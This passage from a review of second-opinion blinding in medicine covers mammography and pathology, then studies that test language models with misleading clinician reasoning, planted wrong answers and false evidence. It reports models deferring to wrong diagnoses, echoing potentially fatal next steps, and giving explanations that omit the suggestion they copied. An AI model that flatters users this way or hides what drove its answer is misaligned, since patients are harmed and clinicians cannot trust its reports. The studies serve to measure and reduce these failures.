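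The table also shows that arbitrators can undo part of the gain from blinding. When the second reader was blinded, full arbitration cut sensitivity by seven points because the third reader dismissed some real cancers. Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues (2004) had already warned in *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* that a panel may miss some cancers in disputed cases. The loss in their data was small, since recalling all 183 disputed cases would have raised the number of cancers found at repeat screens from 4.4 to 4.5 per 1,000 women.

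Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding the second reader at centres that arbitrate. European guidelines used to recommend it too, but the latest version makes no recommendation outside research.

### Hiding a warning and showing it later

Dutch programmes also get a less senior opinion on each mammogram, from the technologist who takes it. If the technologist sees anything suspicious, the radiologist's workstation shows a warning when the case opens. *Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists* (Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues, 2022) tested whether radiologists should see these warnings before forming their own judgment. The programme hid the warnings in alternate months from September 2017 to May 2019, so the study could compare screening with and without them across 109,596 women.

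Radiologists who didn't see the warnings recalled fewer women (2.1% against 2.4%), and the programme found about as many cancers (6.5 per 1,000 against 6.4). The positive predictive value was therefore higher in the blinded months, at 30.6% against 26.2%.

Those totals include a later stage that resembles a reveal step. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist and the technologists reviewed the warnings that had not led to a recall. In the blinded months this review led to 51 further recalls, and 19 of those women had cancer. In the unblinded months it led to two recalls, and one of those women had cancer. Without the review, the programme would have found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the blinded months, so some of the hidden warnings concerned cancers that the radiologists had missed. Six weeks is a long delay for a woman with cancer, and Geertse and colleagues suggest showing the warning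 as soon as the radiologist has finished the first reading.

### Skin biopsies

Evidence from pathologists who diagnose moles and melanomas under the microscope is less favourable to blinding. *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of diagnosing 100 skin biopsies, which an expert panel had sorted into five classes from harmless to invasive melanoma. A single pathologist chose the panel's class 65.3% of the time. Combining the opinions of three pathologists who worked independently raised accuracy to 69.2%. When the second and third could see the earlier diagnoses, accuracy was practically the same, at 69.9%.

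The pathologists agreed more often when they were not blinded. All three chose the same class in 49.9% of blinded readings and 59.8% of unblinded ones. When the combined diagnosis was wrong, they were unanimous in 19.0% of blinded readings and 29.9% of unblinded ones. From these figures, a unanimous diagnosis was right roughly 88% of the time with blinding and 85% without. This loss is much smaller than in the hypothetical case of an AI that copies half the time. But the unblinded third pathologists were noticeably more confident when they agreed with both predecessors, and part of that confidence was unjustified.

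A randomized trial shows the influence of an earlier diagnosis more directly. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 pathologists diagnosed a set of biopsies and diagnosed them again at least a year later. For some cases in the second round, the researchers showed them another pathologist's real diagnosis, which was more or less severe than their own earlier one. Pathologists who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely as those who saw none to raise the severity of their own, and those who saw a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower it. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one.

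These two results are compatible. Pathologists in the trial always saw a diagnosis that contradicted their own, so the trial could measure how much they changed their diagnoses, but not whether seeing a colleague's opinion does more good than harm in ordinary work. In Kerr and colleagues' comparison, the earlier diagnoses were a typical mix of right and wrong, and the benefit from the right ones seems to have offset the harm from the wrong ones. Kerr and colleagues suggest an initial blinded review, followed by a discussion if the diagnoses differ.

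The trial also found similar shifts among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. This is a problem for any procedure that relies on self-restraint. Before digital mammography, full blinding was too complicated for Dutch screening, so second readers aimed not to look at the first opinion until they had decided. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, which studied readers working this way, acknowledges that the first report might have influenced them anyway.

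### Clinical information

If a colleague's verdict can mislead a reader, the patient's history might too. Readers commonly receive clinical information with a test, but when Loy and Irwig (2004) reviewed the subject in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, it was uncertain whether the information made them more accurate.

Most of the evidence in a later systematic review, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, suggests that clinical information makes radiologists more accurate. The review covers 16 studies of accuracy. Three of them measured sensitivity, which rose from 38% to 84% in one, from 67% to 73% in another and from 38% to 52% in the third. Specificity also rose in two of these three, which suggests that radiologists in those studies had not merely become readier to report disease. Six other studies used a measure that combines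 missed disease and false alarms, and found improvements ranging from minimal to significant.

Clinical information may help experienced readers only slightly. *Radiology reporting* describes a 1997 experiment in which five experienced radiologists read a set of plain X-rays without clinical information and, five months later, with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but some of that gain could be due to practice, since the informed reading always came second. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, a study of cancer scans, a trainee gained more than experienced radiologists did, but the study had only one trainee and two experienced readers.

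Clinical information differs from a colleague's verdict because it usually comes from outside the image. A radiologist who is told that a patient has pain at the base of the thumb knows where to look for a fracture, and the X-ray can't show where it hurts. The second reader of a mammogram has the same images the first reader used. The first reader's decision can still be informative, because two people notice different things in the same image, but much of it repeats what the second reader can see.

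Clinical information can make a reader look more useful than they are, even when it is genuine evidence. A radiologist who never looked at the image but reported a scan as suspicious whenever the referral mentioned a lump would be more accurate than chance, but would tell the referring doctor nothing new. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy* therefore proposes combining the clinical information first with a reading made without it, then with a reading made with it, and comparing the accuracy of the two combinations. By that standard, giving readers the history can do harm even when their own accuracy improves, because they may weigh it badly or see what it leads them to expect.

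### From human readers to AI

The rule for settling disagreements should have the same effect with AI, because that effect does not depend on who the second reader is. If a hospital orders a scan whenever either the doctor or the AI recommends one, blinding the AI will probably lead to more scans and more diagnoses, as blinding the second reader did in the Netherlands. If a senior doctor reviews every disagreement instead, blinding will lead to more reviews, and the results will depend on how well the senior doctor judges the disputed cases.

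Most consultations with a chatbot have no such arbitrator. The doctor who made the initial judgment also decides what to do when the AI disagrees, and may be inclined to defend that judgment. In screening, the gains from blinding came partly from a third person who had made neither of the first two decisions, or from a rule that the dissenting reader's vote took effect automatically, and a doctor who dismisses the AI's disagreements gets neither benefit.

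The size of a first reader's influence on a second reader can't be used to estimate a physician's influence on an AI. English second readers made a yes-or-no decision, and their screening programme requires them to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. A language model that lists five diagnoses can add the one a physician suspects while keeping its own first choice, so it gives up less by accepting the physician's view. Models that read both images and text can follow a wrong written suggestion about an image, but their error rates have to be measured separately. Blinding the AI also doesn't protect the human from its influence, since radiologists can anchor on an AI's opinion much as they do on a colleague's.

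The evidence on clinical information supports giving an AI the patient's symptoms and history, but not the doctor's conclusion. Breast screening software could hide the conclusion by masking one field, but masking a field is not possible with a typed question.

An AI is much easier to test for copying than a person is. The pathologists in the randomized trial had to wait at least a year before diagnosing the same biopsies again, so that they would not remember their first answers, whereas a language model can be retested right away in a new conversation.

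## How a clinician's reasoning changes a language model's diagnosis

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions*, gave eight models the cases of 61 patients and varied what a clinician had written about each case. A version of the study with a slightly different title distinguished content steering from sycophancy. The study is probably the most detailed evidence on how reading a clinician's reasoning first can improve or worsen an AI's diagnosis.

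### Three versions of each case

The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes puzzling cases, each followed by specialists' discussion of the diagnosis. The researchers cut each case off before the discussion. A medical student then listed the diagnoses the specialists had considered and the tests that led them to the answer, and an experienced clinician checked the lists.

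Each model received every case in three versions: the patient's story alone, the story with the specialists' reasoning, which always included the correct diagnosis, and the story with misleading reasoning that left it out. In one case the patient had pernicious anaemia, a failure to absorb vitamin B12. The specialists' reasoning listed six possible explanations, including pernicious anaemia, and proposed measuring the patient's B12 and taking a bone-marrow sample. The misleading reasoning kept the other five explanations and replaced the tests with steroids, antibiotics, a full-body scan and discharge with iron tablets.

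The misleading list is therefore a specialist's list with the correct diagnosis missing. It contains no argument against that diagnosis, so the model only has to add it. Real clinicians who have missed a diagnosis may write something less plausible or more persuasive.

The models used the instructions from the trial by Everett and colleagues, which required them to present their own list of diagnoses before combining it with the clinician's. To measure borrowing, Lopez and colleagues had another language model extract diagnoses only from the section of each answer headed as independent analysis, not from the combined list. Any borrowing they found was therefore in the list that a clinician would take for the AI's own opinion.

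Most of the eight models can reason at length before answering, and users can set how much they reason. The researchers tested 21 configurations, each a model at a particular setting. Because answers vary between runs, they ran each version of each case 20 times, which gave 1,220 answers per version for every configuration.

### How much the models borrowed

A typical model configuration listed at least three of the specialists' diagnoses in 65.8% of runs when given only the story, and in 93.5% when also given the specialists' reasoning. Competent diagnosticians think of many of the same conditions, which is why the first figure is high and only the increase can count as borrowing. After reading the specialists' diagnoses, Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting included 10.6 percentage points more of them, while the "instruct" version of Qwen3, which answers without reasoning first, included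 48.5 points more.

The share of runs that repeated at least three of the specialists' next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. This is weaker evidence of steering because the researchers counted next steps anywhere in the answer, including in the combined plan that the instructions asked for.

Specialists' reasoning raised diagnostic inclusion, the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, and inclusion rose in all 21 configurations. Misleading reasoning lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations. The effect of misleading reasoning ranged from a gain of 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Four configurations that answer without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Qwen3 instruct and the basic mode of GPT-5) account for about 60% of the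 total loss, so the average is a poor estimate of the effect on any particular model.

### The break-even point

If clinicians list the correct diagnosis in a share *c* of cases, showing their reasoning to the average configuration leaves diagnostic inclusion unchanged when

20.4 × c = 5.4 × (1 − c)

This gives c = 5.4 / 25.8, or about 21%. Doctors do much better than that. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians working without AI answered 70.8% of medical questions correctly. A doctor who may list several diagnoses should include the correct one even more often. At 70.8%, showing the model the clinician's reasoning would raise its diagnostic inclusion by about 13 percentage points.

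The break-even point varies a lot between models, as the study's supplementary figures make it possible to calculate.

| Configuration | Inclusion alone | After expert reasoning | After misleading reasoning | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 91.7% | 26.8% | 46% |
| GPT-5, basic mode | 75.5% | 95.8% | 65.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% | 87.4% | 27.3% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 89.8% | 67.3% | 14% |
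| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 96.8% | 80.8% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 0% |

Because these numbers include diagnoses that the clinician already had, they may overstate the case against blinding any of the models. Suppose a clinician lists the correct diagnosis in 70% of cases and consults GPT-4o, and that GPT-4o does equally well on the cases the clinician gets right and the ones the clinician gets wrong.

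| | GPT-4o blinded | GPT-4o shown the clinician's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis is on GPT-4o's list | 57% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis is on at least one of the two lists | 87% | 78% |

Showing GPT-4o the clinician's reasoning improves its own list by 15 points but makes the clinician's and model's lists together 9 points worse. GPT-4o can add the correct diagnosis to the combined lists only when the clinician has missed it. In those cases, it supplies the diagnosis 57% of the time when blinded and 27% of the time when shown the reasoning. For any model that misleading reasoning harms, showing the reasoning therefore has no break-even point on the combined measure, because no gain offsets the loss. The size of the loss depends on the model, and for GPT-5 on its high setting it is only half a point.

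The study also tested GPT-4o with real clinicians' errors, drawn from 92 sets of notes that doctors in the trial had written on six patients. Twenty-five sets lacked both the correct diagnosis and the steps needed to reach it. On the cases behind those 25, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis in 96% of runs alone, but in only 61% after reading the notes. The other 67 sets had little room to help, because GPT-4o alone already listed the correct diagnosis in 99% of runs on those cases. Across all 92 sets, reading the notes lowered its rate from 98% to 89%, even though most of the notes were sound. By the same formula, the break-even point shifts to about 98%, meaning the doctors would have had to be right that often for their notes to help overall.

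That figure shouldn't be taken as typical, because about 90% of the loss came from a single patient whose diagnosis nine doctors missed. GPT-4o found that diagnosis in 90% of runs alone, but in only 2% after reading what those doctors had written. For two other patients, the doctors' wrong lists didn't make GPT-4o less accurate, and for a third, it still found the diagnosis in every run after reading eight wrong lists. But the test shows that the gain from expert reasoning can never exceed the share of diagnoses the model would have missed alone. As models get better at diagnosis, they have less to gain from seeing the clinician's view, but a wrong view can still make them miss a diagnosis they would have found.

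### Does expert reasoning improve the ranking?

Someone who favours showing the reasoning could reply that a doctor with six candidate diagnoses needs to know which to pursue, and the specialists' reasoning helped with this too. In all 21 configurations, it raised the rate at which the model ranked the correct diagnosis first. Copying doesn't fully explain this, since a model that copies six diagnoses still has to choose which to put first. GPT-4o ranked the correct one first in 36.3% of runs after expert reasoning, whereas picking at random from a list like the one in the anaemia case would succeed only 17% of the time.

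Part of the improvement probably comes from having fewer options. In *ROUNDS*, the same seven models averaged 76.9% accuracy with multiple-choice options and 57.0% without them. A specialist's list works somewhat like a set of options, one of which is guaranteed to be correct. A list without the correct diagnosis steers the model toward wrong ones. Misleading reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct first choices in 10 of the 21 configurations, and it pushed the correct diagnosis out of the top three more often in all of them.

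The ranking result is still the study's best argument for letting the AI read the clinician's list, but a clinician could get a blinded list first and then ask the model to rank both lists together. Lopez and colleagues did not test that sequence. No clinician in their experiment made a final decision either, so it is unknown whether the better ranking would have helped anyone choose.

### Harmful next steps

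The misleading versions contained 246 next steps that could have harmed the patient through a delayed diagnosis or unnecessary treatment. Clinicians graded the potential harm of each step on a World Health Organization scale. The researchers counted a step as echoed if the model recommended it in at least one of 20 runs.

| Potential harm | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | Average of 21 configurations |
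|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 59% | 39% | 58% |
| Moderate | 88% | 48% | 34% | 55% |
| Severe | 90% | 38% | 31% | 41% |
| Death | 78% | 26% | 11% | 32% |

In 14 of the 21 configurations, echoing fell steadily as the potential harm increased, so most models seem to filter out some of the worst advice, though GPT-4o hardly did.

These percentages overstate the risk in a single consultation, because a step that appeared once in 20 runs counts as much as one that appeared every time. They also include steps that a model would have recommended anyway. The better measure of influence is how much more often a model recommended the harmful steps after reading them than it did without reading them. The increase was 34.2 percentage points for GPT-4o, between 4.5 and 6.5 for the reasoning versions of GPT-5, and at most half a point for Gemini 3 Pro. Blinding would therefore prevent many of GPT-4o's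 harmful recommendations here, but almost none of Gemini 3 Pro's, since it would have made nearly all of them anyway.

### What happens when the clinician argues

The next experiment continued the conversations in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list. The researchers asked the model to choose one diagnosis. A simulated clinician then argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for an alternative that the specialists had found hard to dismiss if it had chosen correctly. Either way, the clinician gave five supporting reasons drawn from the case.

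An ideal adviser would give way to the first argument and resist the second. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of disputes in which the model ends up with the correct diagnosis if the clinician is right in half of them.

| Configuration | Gives way when the clinician is right | Gives way when the clinician is wrong | Ends up correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
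| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 52% |
| Qwen3 instruct | 93.5% | 74.6% | 59% |
| GPT-5, basic mode | 86.4% | 45.7% | 70% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 60% |
| Qwen3 thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 53% |

A model that always gave way to the clinician would score 50%, and so would one that never did. GPT-4o and Llama, which Lopez and colleagues call conformist, are close to the first extreme, and the reasoning version of Qwen3, which they call dogmatic, is close to the second. Neither kind distinguishes right arguments from wrong ones very well. GPT-5 in its basic mode performs best in the table. It changes its diagnosis often, but is nearly twice as likely to do so when the clinician is right as when the clinician is wrong.

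The two rates for each model come from different cases, so the comparison is rough. A strong model's remaining mistakes may involve patients whose symptoms point to the wrong disease, and those mistakes would be hard to correct with any argument.

How much a clinician learns from changing a model's answer also depends on the model. When GPT-4o switches to the clinician's diagnosis, the odds that the clinician is right rise by only about 3%, whereas they roughly quadruple when GPT-5 on its high setting switches. A clinician who doesn't know which kind of model is answering could take GPT-4o's agreement as a sign that the argument was sound. With GPT-4o, only the answer it gave before receiving the clinician's view is very useful as a second opinion.

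The quality of the argument made some difference. GPT-4o abandoned the correct diagnosis in 97.0% of runs for a plausible alternative, and in 78.5% for one that only an inexperienced doctor would propose. Removing the five reasons had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 in its basic mode deferred to a wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when reasons were given and 16.5% when they weren't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 deferred 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without them. The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an argument when it gets one and otherwise treat the clinician's word as authoritative. A hospital that hid a doctor's reasoning from its AI but left in the conclusion would therefore make some models less likely to defer to a wrong diagnosis and others more likely.

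### More reasoning

One alternative to blinding is to let the model reason for longer. With GPT-5, the highest reasoning setting cut the loss caused by a clinician's misleading reasoning from 10.4 points to 1.7. The thinking version of Qwen3 lost 3.9 points, compared with 11.7 for the instruct version. For the Claude models, however, a small reasoning budget seems to be worse than none. Sonnet 4.5 lost 4.9 points with a budget of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) and 3.2 with no extended reasoning, and Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

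The bigger problem with this remedy is that GPT-5 also became harder to correct. The share of correct challenges it accepted fell from 86.4% to 26.3%, as the table of arguments shows. That may be acceptable if the model only gives a second opinion and leaves the doctor to decide, but it is a serious fault if the model is supposed to work through the case with the doctor.

### Telling the model that the clinician is unsure

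The researchers also tried adding a statement to the clinician's reasoning in which the clinician admitted to being unsure and possibly wrong, and asked the model to reach its own conclusions. They report that for GPT-4o, the model that most needed improvement, this raised diagnostic inclusion from 26.8% to 42.1% when the reasoning was misleading. With expert reasoning, inclusion barely changed, going from 91.7% to 90.8%.

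The statement is easy to add, and software could do it automatically, so it doesn't depend on doctors recognizing their own mistakes. But it recovered only about half of the accuracy lost to the misleading reasoning. Blinding would have recovered all of it, since GPT-4o found the correct diagnosis in 56.6% of runs when it read the case alone.

The statement had even less effect against a full argument. When a clinician sounded unsure but argued fully for a plausible alternative, GPT-4o still abandoned a correct diagnosis 85.4% of the time, down from 97.0% without the statement. Adding a system prompt that described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to mistakes lowered the rate to 75.7%. Both measures worked much better when the clinician gave no reasons. In that case, the statement lowered the rate from 64.5% to 29.4%, and the two together lowered it to 15.8%.

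GPT-4o echoed far fewer harmful next steps when given the statement, the system prompt or both. Averaged over those three conditions, the share of severe steps it echoed in at least one run fell from 90.2% to 36.6%, and the share of potentially fatal ones fell from 77.8% to 33.3%.

### Keeping only what most runs recommend

Another remedy is to run the model on the same question many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. This removes harmful suggestions that the model picks up only occasionally.

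Across the 21 configurations, this filter lowered the average share of harmful steps from 58.4% to 21.8% for mild harm, from 54.6% to 23.0% for moderate harm, from 41.0% to 9.7% for severe harm and from 32.1% to 5.3% for potentially fatal steps. In 10 configurations, no potentially fatal steps remained. The filter was much less effective in GPT-4o and Llama, where it was most needed, and 29.6% and 33.3% of the potentially fatal steps remained. Voting removes random errors, but these models repeat the clinician's suggestions so consistently that a majority of runs contain them.

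The reductions are also somewhat inflated. Before filtering, a step counted if it appeared in any of 20 runs, whereas a doctor normally sees only one run. A step that the model recommended in two of the 20 runs would drop out of the totals after filtering, although only one doctor in ten would have seen it.

The filter discards good advice too. Of 214 helpful steps that the specialists had supplied, it kept an average of 73.1% and removed 20.5%, and the models had never repeated the rest. It kept only 51 to 55% for the Gemini models, which borrow least, and 95.8% for GPT-4o. Losing one of these steps does little harm because the clinician had already thought of it. It would matter more if the filter removed a useful test that the clinician had overlooked and the model proposed in only some of its runs. The researchers did not measure how often that happens.

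### Published cases

All 61 cases had appeared in a famous journal, so some of the models may have memorized the answers in training. Lopez and colleagues point out that this should make those models harder to mislead, so the study's estimates of the harm may be too low.

Their supplementary figures give some support to this. For 17 of the configurations, they separated the cases published before the model's training data ended from those published later. On average across these configurations, misleading reasoning lowered diagnostic inclusion by 0.7 points on the older cases and 5.6 points on the newer ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning did 1 point better after misleading reasoning on the older cases and 7.5 points worse on the newer ones. According to the study's text, no configuration did significantly better on older cases, but the accompanying table marks a significant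 difference for all four Sonnet 4.5 settings after misleading reasoning.

The older and newer cases may differ in other ways, and each model had only 20 to 43 newer cases. Still, real patients are always new cases. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were among the most easily misled models, but they were also the only two for which every case was new. Part of their apparent weakness may be that they could not have memorized the answers.

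### Newer models

The newest models in the study date from around the end of 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. No one seems to have fully repeated the experiment on later models, but Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, ran related tests on Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-plus and GPT-4o. They used 308 multiple-choice questions, which are easier than the journal's cases and don't allow a model to add a diagnosis taken from the clinician to a longer list.

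Claude Sonnet 5 usually kept its own answer when it was given only a differing opinion. It switched to a specialist's answer 14.4% of the time and to a medical student's 3.5% of the time. It deferred much more readily to a physician with a good record. Researchers told the model that the physician had been right in all of the last nine cases and that the model had been wrong in all of them. It then corrected 69.5% of its mistakes when the physician was right, and abandoned 11.1% of its correct answers when the physician was wrong. When the researchers reversed the record, those figures fell to 18.6% and 1.1%.

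So the newer model still has a tradeoff between accepting correction and resisting error, though a more favorable one than GPT-4o had in the argument tests. The reversed record also suggests that the uncertainty statement, by warning a model about the clinician, might make it ignore good advice as well as bad. Zhu and colleagues conclude that making AI harder to persuade is not a solution in itself.

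When Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a fabricated argument for a wrong answer, it abandoned 31.2% of its correct answers, far below the 97.0% that Lopez and colleagues found. Exact figures from one test therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold in another. The rate was probably lower partly because Zhu and colleagues used easier questions. They also argued for every wrong option, including the implausible ones, whereas the 97.0% refers to alternatives that specialists had struggled to rule out.

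Patients' opinions can sway recent models too. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient insist three times on a wrong but closely related diagnosis, without reporting new symptoms. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, usually to one that neither it nor the patient had put first, so counting only agreement with the patient would miss most of the changes.

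## Tests that plant a wrong suggestion in the prompt

Most tests of how easily a model follows its user are simpler than those of Lopez and colleagues. Researchers add a wrong suggestion to questions with known answers and measure how far accuracy falls. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so a consistent fall over thousands of questions must come from the suggestion.

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that models defer to answers their users assert, and Turpin and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning can leave out a factor that influenced its answer (both described in Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*). If the explanation omits the doctor's suggestion, the doctor can't tell from reading it that the model copied the suggestion.

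Newer models still adopt planted suggestions and often don't mention them. Linzmayer and Elhadad gave three reasoning models 8,627 medical multiple-choice questions. In one condition, they added a sentence saying that a particular wrong option was correct, without giving a reason. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the three, chose that option 49% of the time, and a small DeepSeek model chose it 73% of the time. In a subset of the questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's answers didn't mention the planted sentence, and 61% of those answers chose the planted option.

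Mentions of the planted sentence were much more common in the two open models' full reasoning than in their final answers. A second model, coached on what steered reasoning looks like, read one open model's full reasoning and detected 78% of the steered decisions, while wrongly flagging 5% of unaffected answers. It never detected more than 32% from final answers alone. Developers of leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so keeping a suggestion out of the prompt is easier than detecting its influence afterwards.

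### False evidence and false conclusions

A misleading prompt may contain a false conclusion, such as a colleague's wrong diagnosis, or false evidence, such as an invented guideline. Blinding an AI to human judgments removes only the conclusion, so a test that plants false evidence can't measure the benefit of blinding.

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one false statement supporting a wrong option, usually in the form of evidence, to each of 10,932 medical questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, usually to the option that the statement supported.

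| False statement | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Attributed to a guideline, discharge note or official procedure | 69.5% |
| Stated as plain fact | 65.2% |
| Attributed to the patient | 18.5% |
| Invented exception or contraindication | 64.1% |
| Wrong threshold or reference value | 60.9% |
| Striking but irrelevant detail | 20.9% |

The most damaging statements looked like medical rules. A doctor who read a forged guideline might be misled too, so some of this trust is reasonable. Some questions were also flawed. A panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers checked a sample and judged that the original answer was still correct after the statement was added in only 84.3% of cases.

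Wrong suggestions did less harm when the prompt also contained competing claims. When it included a true statement for the right answer and a false one for every wrong answer, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no statements. A clinician who types in a single suspected diagnosis creates the more harmful case, a suggestion with no competing claims.

Linzmayer and Elhadad compared false evidence with false conclusions, using the same questions and wrong options for both. False conclusions stated without evidence swayed all three models more than false evidence did.

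| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 14B version | 63% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

This favours blinding, because blinding removes the more harmful element. But the assertion's effect on GPT-5.4 depended heavily on its apparent source. It raised the share of answers matching the planted option by 71 percentage points when it seemed to come from an authority, 53 points when it had no source, and 4 points when it came from a patient. A model may treat an unattributed statement that option B is correct much like an answer key. A doctor's typed suspicion is clearly one person's opinion, so it probably has less influence.

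Experiments by Zhu and colleagues support that reading. Even a specialist's bare opinion rarely changed a model's answer, and the reasons given mattered more than the person's rank. GPT-4o corrected 58.0% of its mistakes when a medical student gave the right answer with a sound argument, but only 36.4% when a specialist did so without an argument. This is consistent with the finding about bare assertions, because the clinicians here gave the answer and the reasons together, while Linzmayer and Elhadad tested the two separately.

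The adviser's rank still has some effect by itself. In one check, *ROUNDS* kept the wording of the wrong advice the same and changed only its source. GPT-5-mini's final accuracy was 64.9% when the advice came from clinicians and 71.8% when it came from laypeople.

Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Jeong and colleagues separated a user's wrong answer from the bad reasoning behind it. They tested ten open models on 1,430 medical questions and 294 mathematics problems. In seven of the models, the wrong answer and the bad reasoning together did less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Yesil Science, a digital-health site, considers this good news because a defence would then need to neutralize only one of them.

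When the effects of a wrong answer and the bad reasoning for it overlap, a hospital that hides only a doctor's conclusion, or only the argument for it, gets less protection than the separate effects would suggest. Suppose the wrong answer alone lowers a model's accuracy by 20 points, the bad reasoning alone lowers it by 15, and the two together lower it by 25. Removing the reasoning then recovers only 5 points, because the answer alone still lowers accuracy by 20.

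A mistaken diagnosis can also come to look like evidence. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how doctors may copy it from one progress note to the next until it reads like confirmed history. Blinding an AI to the current doctor's judgment would leave an earlier doctor's mistake in the chart. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study that tested models on false claims in clinical notes and on social media, and found that they can pass these claims on.

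### Patients with a favoured diagnosis

*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) combined a wrong conclusion with slanted evidence. A language model played patients in 1,273 exam cases. In the biased version, the patient believed a tempting wrong answer and emphasized the facts that fitted it, though the contrary facts remained in the story. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, each held three rounds of conversation with the patient and then chose among four answers.

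| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

The weaker models lost the most accuracy, and the worst did no better than random guessing. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of every model's errors matched the patient's belief, which they take as a sign of systematic conformity. Passing that threshold is weak evidence compared with the fall in accuracy, because a model choosing at random among the three wrong answers would match the belief a third of the time.

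Deleting the patient's stated diagnosis would probably not have restored all the lost accuracy, because the slanted history would remain. The researchers instead had another model, o1-mini, diagnose the patient from the finished conversation. This raised accuracy with biased patients by about 10 to 39 points for most of the six models. It did not test blinding, because o1-mini could see the patient's belief. The gain may have come from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since it was built for careful reasoning.

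### Wrong suggestions about images

Written suggestions can reduce accuracy even more when the evidence is an image. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how Dietrich and colleagues tested ten models on 400 exam questions, half of them with images. A confident, expert-sounding statement lowered average accuracy from 84.8% to 63.7% on the text questions and from 59.5% to 14.6% on the image questions. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the models must often have followed the text over the image.

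In a second test, reported in *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), ten models that read both images and text chose one of 12 labels for each of 240 real chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist had confirmed the main finding and picked a plausible wrong one. The models then saw the same X-rays with accurate or misleading text of the kind used in hospitals, such as a preliminary note, an earlier report or the reason for the examination.

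The preliminary note is the closest match to a human's initial judgment. A misleading note changed an average of 78.1% of the answers that models had got right from the X-ray alone, and 85.3% of the new answers repeated the note's wrong finding. An accurate note changed only 13.3% of the correct answers. The newest commercial models did no better than the rest. GPT-5.5, for example, had an overall accuracy of 30.4% with the image alone, 70.8% with an accurate note and 10.8% with a misleading one.

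A blinded system would not see the note, but it would normally still see the reason for the examination. A misleading reason changed 45.6% of the models' correct answers. Misleading images were less likely to lead the models to a particular wrong answer. Showing them an X-ray from a different patient with the wrong finding changed 35.7% of their correct answers, but only 18.0% of the changed answers matched that finding.

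The models averaged only 24% accuracy from the image alone, so many of the correct answers that later changed may have been lucky guesses. Guesses change easily, so the 78.1% probably overstates the effect on a model that could read the images well. The match between the new answers and the note is better evidence of the note's influence, since random errors would match the planted finding only about 9% of the time.

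An accuracy score can also hide the problem. On average, models scored 66.2% with accurate notes and 9.3% with misleading ones. If the notes were right 70% of the time, the average model would score about 49% with them, twice what it scored without them. But a reader who simply believed the notes would be right 70% of the time, so relying on the model would make that reader less accurate.

### Clinicians given the same cue

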